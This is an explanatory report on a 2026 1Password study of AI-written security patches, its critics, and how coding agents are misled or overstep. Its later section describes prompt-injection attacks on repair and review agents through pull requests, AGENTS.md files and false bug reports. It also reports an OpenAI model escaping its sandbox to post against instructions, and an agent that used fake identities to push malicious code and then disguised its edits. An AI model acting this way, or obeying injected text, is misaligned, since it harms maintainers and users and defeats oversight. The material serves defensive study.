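In August 2026, 1Password, which makes a password manager, published a study of how well AI models repair complex flaws that have just become public. The current account of the results, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), counts 26.0% of 6,080 patches as clean fixes. Trail of Bits reanalyzed the same data and found that 86% of patches blocked the known attack when agents could test their work and had not been told to apply a wrong fix. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the probability that an AI-written patch for an ordinary flaw is correct.

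### Six new flaws and 6,480 attempts

The study was the first project of Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's new research team. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws in open-source software. Each project had already published a fix that changed several files, functions or code paths, and the researchers used these fixes as the standard of comparison.

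| Software | What an attacker could do | Made public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications | Run code without logging in | 26 March |
| ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 7 April |
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent | Run code by planting instructions in text the agent reads | 23 April |
| Linux kernel (the "Copy Fail" flaw) | Gain greater privileges on a machine they can already use | 29 April |
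| Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox with some help from the user | 12 May |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 12 May |

Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team chose recent flaws so that models wouldn't remember the fixes. PatchBench disguised old flaws instead.

The researchers ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. They used three environments. One asked for a patch in a single attempt, another let the agent revise its patch with the help of an automatic validator, and the third left it free to explore. Nine prompt templates varied the style of the request and the accuracy of the information in it. With 20 attempts at each combination, each model tried each flaw

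20 × 3 × 9 = 540 times,

which makes 6,480 attempts for two models and six flaws. An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including an automatic check. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to have looked for the published fix.

Language models did most of the grading, and people reviewed only some of the patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the study averaged the two verdicts.

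| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw and does no other harm | 26.0% |
| Fixes the flaw but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixes the flaw but adds a new one | 2.3% |
| Leaves the flaw and adds a new one | about 2.3% |

1Password adds the last three rows to get its figure of 53.9%. The first two of those rows come from TechRadar's *Shock horror*, and the third is the remainder. By the study's count, fewer than one patch in 20 added a vulnerability, and the usual failure was an incomplete repair, although TechRadar described AI patching as mostly "robbing Peter to pay Paul".

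The second row includes patches that rejected valid input and patches that replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. About 44% of the patches that closed the flaw without adding a new one also wrongly changed something else.

### Fragile fixes

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also what 1Password calls fragile, meaning they blocked a route to the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. In Spring AI, text from a user could reach an expression evaluator, which runs instructions written as text. This simplified Python function has the same kind of flaw but isn't Spring AI's code.

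```python
def in_city(record, city):
    rule = "record['city'] == '" + city + "'"
    return eval(rule)
```

If the user types `Paris`, the function builds the text `record['city'] == 'Paris'` and Python's `eval` runs it. If an attacker types `x' or delete_files() or 'x`, the first quotation mark in that input ends the city name early, and `eval` runs `delete_files()` as well.

Both models often tried to fix Spring AI by escaping certain characters, which means marking them so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. Here, that patch would put a backslash before every quotation mark:

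```python
    city = city.replace("'", "\\'")
```

The original attack now fails, but the attacker can type `\' or delete_files() #` instead. The patch adds its backslash next to the attacker's, and Python reads the pair as one ordinary backslash. The quotation mark then ends the name as before, and the `#` makes Python ignore the rest of the line.

1Password recommended fixing Spring AI by switching to a restricted evaluator. In the example, an evaluator that can only compare values would never run `delete_files()`, whatever the attacker typed. The study could still count a fragile patch as clean if the graders found no remaining way to reach the flaw, so some of the 26.0% may fail against a new attack.

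### What correct and incorrect guidance changed

Some prompts told the agent what had caused the flaw and how to fix it. According to 1Password's 26 October revision, 31% of patches were clean when this guidance was correct, and 15% were clean when it was wrong about the cause or the kind of fix needed.

Earlier accounts reported a much larger difference. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer, quotes a "fix rate" of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong. That rate appears to count every patch that closed the original flaw, even if it changed other behaviour, whereas the 31% counts only clean fixes. If so, good guidance mainly helped the models find the flaw and did much less to keep them from breaking other things.

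With wrong guidance, the reported rate of all fixes is suspiciously close to the rate of clean fixes. If both are right, nearly every patch that fixed a flaw despite wrong guidance was also clean, although many of the study's other fixes were not. 1Password may have compared its new clean-fix rate with an old figure for all fixes, in which case the clean-fix rate with wrong guidance is below 15%.

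Wrong guidance clearly did harm on both measures. If a tool passes a scanner's diagnosis to a repair agent and that diagnosis identifies the wrong function, the agent could repair the wrong thing.

### Trail of Bits on the working conditions

In *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, published on 15 September, Trail of Bits argued that the study's conditions made 26% a poor guide to ordinary patching. Two of the nine prompts, which account for 22% of the data, told agents to apply the wrong fix. In one environment, which accounts for 36% of the data, agents could not build or run the code. Both models ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, and 1Password did not measure how much a higher setting would have helped.

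The wrong-fix prompts affected the result less than critics suggest. If 15% of the patches from those prompts were clean, the other prompts averaged about 29% clean patches. Even if none were clean, the other prompts averaged only about 33%. The ban on testing is a stronger objection, since few developers would stop an agent from compiling its own patch.

The choice of flaws matters even more. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% on one flaw to 60% on another, so a different six could have produced a very different average. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of that average at about nine percentage points, so two standard errors either side would span about 8% to 44%. The researchers picked these flaws for their difficulty, so even that range would apply only to flaws like them.

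The agents' instructions also didn't match the grading. Agents with a working exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders then looked for other ways to reach the flaw, so an agent could follow its instructions exactly and still fail. This is an unfair test of what the models can do, but it resembles how repair tools work when they rely heavily on rerunning the original attack, as many do.

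### Errors in the grading

When people reviewed a sample of the patches, they agreed with a model's grade of its own work in 65.9% of cases. They agreed more often about the original flaw (87.7%) than about whether the patch had introduced a new bug (70.5%). The two models also gave different outcomes to 36.8% of the same patches.

Some errors made the models look worse than they were. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ patches treated an intended change in behaviour as a regression.

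Other grading problems made the AI patches look better than they were. The Linux developers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one place too many or too few. They corrected it in their next change, but the graders received only the first fix as their reference answer. Mierczuk and colleagues later compared the code directly and found the same error in 248 of the AI patches, of which the graders had caught only 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the memory error into another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

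These errors make the 26% figure less precise, and the two largest documented ones suggest that the true figure is lower, not higher.

flyingpenguin goes further and accuses 1Password of disinformation, because the paper's authors knew about the grading errors and still led with the uncorrected figures. The complaint about emphasis is fair. But the evidence for it comes from the paper itself, and 1Password released every patch so that others could check the grades, which makes an intention to deceive hard to believe.

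### The missing human baseline

Ottenheimer's better argument is that the study never measured how often people get the same repairs right. A 26% success rate would mean something very different if people succeeded 30% of the time than if they succeeded 90% of the time. The paper offers only its authors' impression that developers have a good chance of noticing wrong guidance. Ottenheimer points out that the paper documents faults in the initial versions of two human fixes, one for Linux and one for the web server freenginx, but two cases are far too few to give a rate.

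Trail of Bits has a larger record from checking whether its clients' patches work after security assessments. Its engineers looked at the first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities from 236 assessments between 2024 and 2026, and 283 of them, or 12.5%, did not fully resolve the problem. The developers knew the software, had detailed reports and expected a review. Clients sometimes correct a mistake after an informal conversation, so the true rate of failed first attempts may be higher.

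This is useful background for the 1Password study, but the two failure rates aren't comparable. Trail of Bits counted fixes that left the reported problem unresolved, while 1Password also counted fixes that damaged other behaviour. Trail of Bits included all the flaws its engineers found, while 1Password chose only difficult ones. Trail of Bits says a direct comparison would need the same tasks and conditions.

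### The same crash in two freenginx fixes

The paper also examined two patches from Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits' reply discusses one of them, a repair to the part of freenginx that runs Perl code. An agent wrote the patch under an engineer's direction.

The original bug concerned a callback, a piece of code that a program stores to run later. Perl could destroy the callback before freenginx used it, so freenginx then used memory that no longer held what it expected. There were three ways to trigger this. The agent's patch closed two of them, and it also introduced a new crash:

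1. The patch made freenginx keep the callback alive until it was needed.
2. If a request timed out first, freenginx marked the request as unusable and then released the callback.
3. Releasing the callback could run more Perl code, which might try to use the request.
4. The request was no longer usable, so the process handling it crashed.

The maintainer closed the pull request and wrote a separate fix. That fix blocked all three routes but introduced the same crash, which someone connecting to the server could trigger, according to flyingpenguin. Trail of Bits accepts the paper's criticism of its patch.

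The maintainer's fix was better because it covered every route to the original bug. But neither the patch's author nor the person who rejected it foresaw what would happen when a request ended early. A reviewer who knows the project well can therefore miss the same fault as an agent. A test that cut off a request at the right moment might have revealed the fault to both.

Trail of Bits also published the review history of 186 Patch the Planet pull requests that maintainers had merged or closed by 14 September. Maintainers merged 126, or 67.7%. They explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds, and closed most of the other 56 for reasons such as another change replacing the patch. The security fix itself changed during review in 33 of the merged pull requests, about a quarter.

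The company then searched about 33,500 later commits for signs that its patches had caused problems. It found at least 15 faults, ten of which affected how the software worked, but no exploitable vulnerability. In one case, a patch to the encryption library go-jose stopped a crash but exposed a gap in another check, so the library could accept a message whose key was the wrong length for its stated encryption method. This search will miss faults that nobody has fixed yet.

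These results are more encouraging than 1Password's, but they come from agents working with security engineers and then maintainers. Human review led to revisions in a quarter of the merged fixes.

### Scholarship and interests

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticizes the research quality of the 1Password paper. The paper claims there is very little prior work and cites 19 sources, mostly corporate blog posts. It leaves out Meta's AutoPatchBench, an obvious predecessor. It describes comments from three people in the industry, whom the authors thank, as "peer review", and it contains errors in arithmetic and in a diagram. Hussain wants a correction or a retraction.

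Most of these faults don't affect the patch counts, and Hussain partly acknowledges this by leaving the evaluation to other critics. The faults do suggest that nobody checked the paper carefully. Reading the earlier research might also have warned its authors against relying on models as graders.

Each side has something to gain. 1Password used the study to launch a research team that advertises its "scientific rigor", and reporters covered it the same day. Trail of Bits sells security assessments and built Patch the Planet with OpenAI, whose model the study tested, and the paper had criticised one of its patches. All three authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, according to Hussain, who once worked there herself. Ottenheimer had criticised 1Password over unrelated matters shortly before. The patches are public, so readers can check the figures themselves.

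### 1Password's reply

1Password defends the test conditions as ones developers plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken information about a flaw. It accepts feedback that these constraints may have held the agents back, and suggests testing next whether stronger checks improve the results. Its revised title describes the vulnerabilities as "complex" and "novel", after Ottenheimer complained that the original title left out their complexity. The 26.0% figure is unchanged, and the revised post does not add a human baseline or respond to the specific complaints about grading. According to a note at the end, Hoodlet was not an author of the October updates.

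The post and the original paper also differ on what the researchers expected. Mierczuk and colleagues predicted in the paper that models would fail or add a new vulnerability more than 30% of the time. The post gives their hypothesis as a success rate above 67%, which is nearly the opposite and makes the result sound more surprising.

Anthropic, whose model was one of the two tested, told 1Password that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running the code instead of only reading it, with experts making the final decision.

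### Why 86% and 26% answer different questions

Trail of Bits calculated its figure from trials in which agents could run code and were not told to apply a wrong fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied exploit.

| | 26.0% | 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts counted | All 6,080 | The 3,067 with more reasonable conditions |
| What a patch had to do | Close every known route to the flaw without a new vulnerability or a wrong change in behaviour | Stop the supplied exploit |
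| Evidence | The average of two models' grades | Recorded test results |

The patch to `greet` that blocked only 100-letter names would count towards the 86%, but not as a clean fix. The agents also had an advantage on the easier test, since many of them could run the exploit themselves and revise their patches until it failed.

Better conditions explain only part of the gap. The study graded 26.0% of its 6,080 patches as clean, or about 1,580. Even if all of these came from the 3,067 attempts that Trail of Bits selected, the clean-fix rate in that group would be about 52%, which is 34 points below the 86% that stopped the exploit. At least a third of the patches in the group therefore stopped the exploit without earning a clean grade.

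### The OpenSSF guide's advice

The Open Source Security Foundation's guide assesses both figures. In *Do not presume AI can correctly fix all vulnerabilities*, Wheeler notes that the 26% applies only to complex flaws. News summaries often omitted this limit. CyberScoop mentioned the complexity but presented the result as a finding about generative AI in general. Wheeler considers the 86% far too high as a measure of full repairs and also cites PatchBench's figure of roughly half.

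Wheeler advises developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. He says models can be especially good at repairs to one line or a few adjacent lines when told what to fix. They are weakest when a repair depends on how a particular project works or requires changes to several parts of it. He limits this judgement to the models of 2026 and expects the weakness to take time to disappear.

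The guide also repeats the 1Password paper's warning that reviewers may spend most of their time rejecting bad patches when the flaws are complex. Understanding the code well enough to judge a repair can take as much work as writing one. If a share *p* of patches are clean, a reviewer reading them one at a time will go through 1/*p* patches on average to find a clean one. That is fewer than two at the 60% rate for the easiest of the six flaws, but about 33 at a 3% rate, when the reviewer would almost certainly do better to write the fix.

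## The Gemini CLI flaw and other cases of agents misled or overstepping

One of the six flaws in the 1Password study was in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and it shows a risk that remains even when an agent's patches are good. A repair agent reads text that outsiders can write, such as bug reports, pull request comments and the code of the project's dependencies, and it often holds credentials that let it change the project. Someone with no right to edit the code may therefore be able to get the agent to edit it.

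The usual method is prompt injection, which means putting text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats the text as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. UK Government BEIS's *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents, hides such instructions in bug reports, code comments and README files, all of which agents read in ordinary work.

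### What Gemini CLI trusted

Developers can run Gemini CLI by hand or through GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts in response to events in a repository. A project might use the service to have Gemini CLI review each new pull request or sort new bug reports. These runs happen without user interaction, which Google calls headless mode. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a public copy of the April advisory, describes two faults that affected them.

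One problem was that Gemini CLI, when run in headless mode, automatically trusted the folder it worked in and loaded settings from it. A person using the tool by hand had to mark the folder as trusted first. A workflow that reviews pull requests copies the proposed files into that folder, so an attacker could open a pull request containing settings that made the machine run commands of their choosing.

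The other fault concerned the list of commands the agent could run. An owner might permit only `echo`, which prints text. But if the owner also used `--yolo`, which lets the agent act without asking for confirmation, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, and a rule permitting `echo` allowed every command. Instructions hidden in a bug report could then lead the agent to run any command. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows that sort bug reports from the public, so owners who followed that advice and used `--yolo` had much less protection than they thought.

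Either fault could let an attacker run commands on the machine that hosted the agent. The credentials there determined what the attacker could do next. A token with write access to the repository, for example, would have let them change the project's code. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 10.0, the highest possible score. An attacker needed no privileges and no help from a user, and the damage could spread beyond Gemini CLI.

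The flaw affected only headless use. Google told everyone who ran Gemini CLI through its GitHub action to check their workflows, but the danger was greatest where the agent handled material from strangers. Version 0.39.1 requires owners to trust a folder explicitly in headless mode and enforces the command list even with `--yolo` on. Google's action installs the latest version by default, so only projects whose settings specified an older version needed to upgrade by hand.

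Owners still had to decide what to trust. If a workflow handles only trusted collaborators' work, Google tells them to set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. If it handles outsiders' work, Google tells them to harden the workflow before setting the variable. An owner who sets it just to get a broken workflow running again brings back the first fault.

PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* summarises research from the Black Hat security conference on attacks against Claude Code and Codex as well as Gemini CLI. Nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the researchers disclosed the attacks.

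### Instructions that arrive with a pull request

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. They tested agents from four providers, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent. They mostly used the providers' own configurations, but changed Gemini's so that an outsider's pull request could start a run with access to the project's secrets. The agents reviewed pull requests or sorted bug reports and did not repair flaws, but a repair agent would read much of the same material.

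The results depended on where the attacker put the instructions. Many projects guide AI tools with a file such as AGENTS.md, which Trail of Bits recommends. An attacker can add or change this file in a pull request, and the workflow may load the attacker's version as the project owner's guidance before anyone has accepted it. These attacks succeeded against seven of the nine models tested, while instructions in the text of a pull request or bug report misled only three.

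Both attacks that used such a file failed against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 but succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran each attack only five times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate as high as 43%. They reported every successful attack to the providers, who may have changed their software since.

One attack needed no credentials. It used a pull request that added a security check with a subtle weakness, along with a file telling the AI reviewer that another team would examine that kind of code. Claude didn't point out the weakness in its review, but did when the file was absent. In a project that merges whatever an AI reviewer approves, this attack would put the weak check into the main version.

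### Bug reports that ask for the wrong change

An attacker doesn't have to hide an instruction, because a bug report is already a request to change code. Suppose `greet` has been correctly patched to return an error for names of 64 characters or more. Someone reports that customers with long names have been getting errors since the last release and asks the project to remove the new check. The complaint is accurate, but an agent that removes the check restores the overflow, and the project's tests will all still pass if they contain only short names.

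In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) tested this kind of deception on private copies of five Python projects, including Django. They had a small language model write 51 misleading reports and gave them to SWE-agent, a research repair agent running Claude Sonnet 4. Two security experts judged whether each patch did what the attacker wanted.

| What the report tried to do | Reports | Succeeded | Flagged by the best filter | Failed the project's tests | Security concern in Copilot's review |
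|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Add test code that leaks secrets or runs outside commands | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Waste effort on plausible but pointless work | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Make the agent do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 12 | 30 |

Overall, 90% of the reports succeeded, but 13 of the 46 successes only wasted effort. Of the 38 reports that tried to make the software or its test machines less secure, 33 (87%) succeeded.

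The best filter was OpenAI's o4-mini with a short prompt asking whether a report looked suspicious. It also flagged three of 100 genuine reports, which a project could probably tolerate. Ready-made filters did much worse, and Meta's LlamaGuard caught nothing. CodeQL raised no alerts when run on the finished patches. GitHub's Copilot raised a security concern about 30 patches, but only one of those concerns was among its high-confidence comments. Together, the best filter and Copilot's review caught 35 of the 51, provided that a person read and acted on Copilot's comments.

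Each false report cost about $0.0003 to write, while the agent's attempt to resolve it cost an average of $0.87. Even an attacker whose reports mostly fail can therefore waste a project's money and its reviewers' time.

These models date from the first half of 2025. A larger test from September 2026 used newer models and set a harder task for the attacker. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 150 real bug reports and wrote five misleading versions of each, which asked for the real fix plus a small extra feature containing a flaw. An attack counted as successful only if the patch passed the tests for the real bug and contained the working flaw. Attacks succeeded in 52.5% of cases with GPT-5-Mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with a DeepSeek model.

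The agents fixed the genuine bugs about as often as they did with honest reports, so maintainers couldn't detect the attack by looking for failed repairs. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) had already shown how flawed code can pass every test if the flaw is in a branch that runs only on input the attacker chooses. Attacks based on that work succeeded only 19 to 26% of the time when Trad and colleagues reran them.

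The newer attacks may be less useful in practice than the success rates suggest. The planted code took its input from environment variables, which are settings on the machine that runs the program. An outsider would need another way to change those settings, and someone who can already do that may not need the planted flaw.

Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models, and 85.4% of the attacks succeeded. Because the reports were selected this way, the attacks' success rate against the other models was 100%, so the result doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. The result is also weak evidence of how Opus 4.5 would do on the full set.

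Detection was unreliable even when the detector had the report, the patch and the static analysis results. The best model in this setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 75.8% of cases correctly. In a sample of 600 attacks that the detectors missed, the most common reason was that the model treated the planted code as part of an ordinary fix or feature.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

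An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody has tried to mislead it. In two incidents in 2026, agents tried to contribute to public projects without permission, though neither agent was a repair product.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules asked for a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed the rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was meant to block outside access, then opened the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to set records with it. As in prompt injection, the model followed outside text over its owner's instruction, though the contest's rules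 were not an attack.

The second, more serious incident came in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' hacking skills on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One Mythos 5 agent tried to solve its task by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

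AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The incident therefore can't show how often a repair agent would do something similar.

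The same effort included hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to find and run, so a project's repair agent could face prompt injection from another agent as well as from a human attacker.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The simplest safeguard is to give an agent fewer permissions. Isbarov and colleagues tested several limits against nine of their attacks and used five harmless reviews to check whether the agent could still do its job.

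| Safeguard | Harmless reviews that still worked, of 5 | Attacks that still succeeded, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the access token where the agent can read it | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including its ability to run commands | 4 | 5 |
| Remove files such as AGENTS.md before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| All three limits above | 4 | 2 |
| Respond only to trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
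| Stop the agent from merging | 4 | 9 |

Every project should adopt the first limit, which takes one line in a settings file and had no downside in these tests. Without it, GitHub's standard step for copying a repository saves the workflow's access token on the machine, where a misled agent can find and publish it.

Stopping the agent from merging blocked none of the nine attacks, because they aimed to steal credentials, corrupt a review or run up the owner's bill, and none of those needs a merge. The restriction is still worth having for a repair agent, since otherwise a deceived agent can merge a harmful change straight into the main version. Responding only to trusted authors blocked all nine, but it also shuts out the strangers whose bug reports and patches many open-source projects rely on.

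Permissions can't stop an agent from making a harmful change in a file it is allowed to edit. In the `greet` example, the agent can't repair the function without permission to edit it, and the change requested in the false report is to those same lines.

### Separating the reader from the writer

Another approach uses one agent to read outsiders' text and a second to write code. The first agent might pass on only a few fixed items, such as the name of a function, an input and the expected result. The second agent, which holds the credentials, would never see the original report, so instructions hidden in it couldn't reach that agent directly. Przymus and colleagues mention CaMeL, a Google design that keeps user-supplied data separate from the program's own instructions, but they didn't test it.

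Separating the reader from the writer works only if the handover between them is strict. In the Black Hat research that PointGuard AI describes, Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one stage of a workflow to the next. Even a strict handover can pass on a false claim. For example, the reader could accurately report that `greet` rejects a 70-character name and that the user expects a greeting, and the writer might then remove the check.

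The trigger for a repair therefore matters too. OSS-Fuzz gives CodeMender a crash that the service has observed itself, which is much harder to fake than a complaint. GitHub's Agentic Autofix starts from an alert that someone with write access has assigned. Both agents still read the project's code and comments, some of which outsiders may have written.

### Isolated builds and records of authorship

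A repair agent has to build and test its patches, which means running code that may be malicious. Running it on a temporary machine with no credentials and no internet access limits what the code can steal or damage. The malicious test code requested in ten of the reports in Przymus and colleagues' study would do far less harm on such a machine.

Isolation has to work from the start and cover every way out. According to PointGuard AI, Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox had started, and Claude Code leaked data through a website that its rules allowed. OpenAI's model found a way out of its isolation within an hour. A sandbox also doesn't protect against a flaw in the patch itself, which enters the codebase when someone merges the patch.

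Przymus and colleagues recommend recording which report led to each patch, which agent wrote it and the results of the checks. If a project later discovers that a report was false, it can use these records to find and review every change that came from the same source. The records help only after the event, and they are only as reliable as the identities in them, because an attacker who steals an agent's token can make changes under the agent's name. AISI's case also shows why an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own history.

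### Approval by a second party

A human maintainer stopped the malicious code in the AISI case, but AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the incident prompted security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. The agent had invented identities to add support for its code, so requiring two approvals helps only if maintainers know that two different people gave them.

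Using an AI reviewer as the second party is cheaper, but the text that misled the first agent may mislead the reviewer too. Asking a person to approve each run before the agent starts blocks an attack only if the person refuses. Once they agree, the agent reads the same hostile text with the same credentials.

People also need the right information to judge a patch. The reviewers in Przymus and colleagues' study found the false reports plausible at first glance. On closer inspection, they easily spotted requests to send secrets to an outside server, but requests to undo a security fix were harder to recognise. A patch that deletes two lines from `greet` looks harmless unless the reviewer checks why someone added them. Przymus and colleagues suggest giving agents project rules, such as never reversing a security fix, and checking the finished patch against them. A project could apply that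 rule by automatically requiring a security specialist's approval for any patch that removes lines added by an earlier security fix. This would catch the simplest version of the `greet` attack, but not a patch that keeps the check and raises its limit from 64 to 640.
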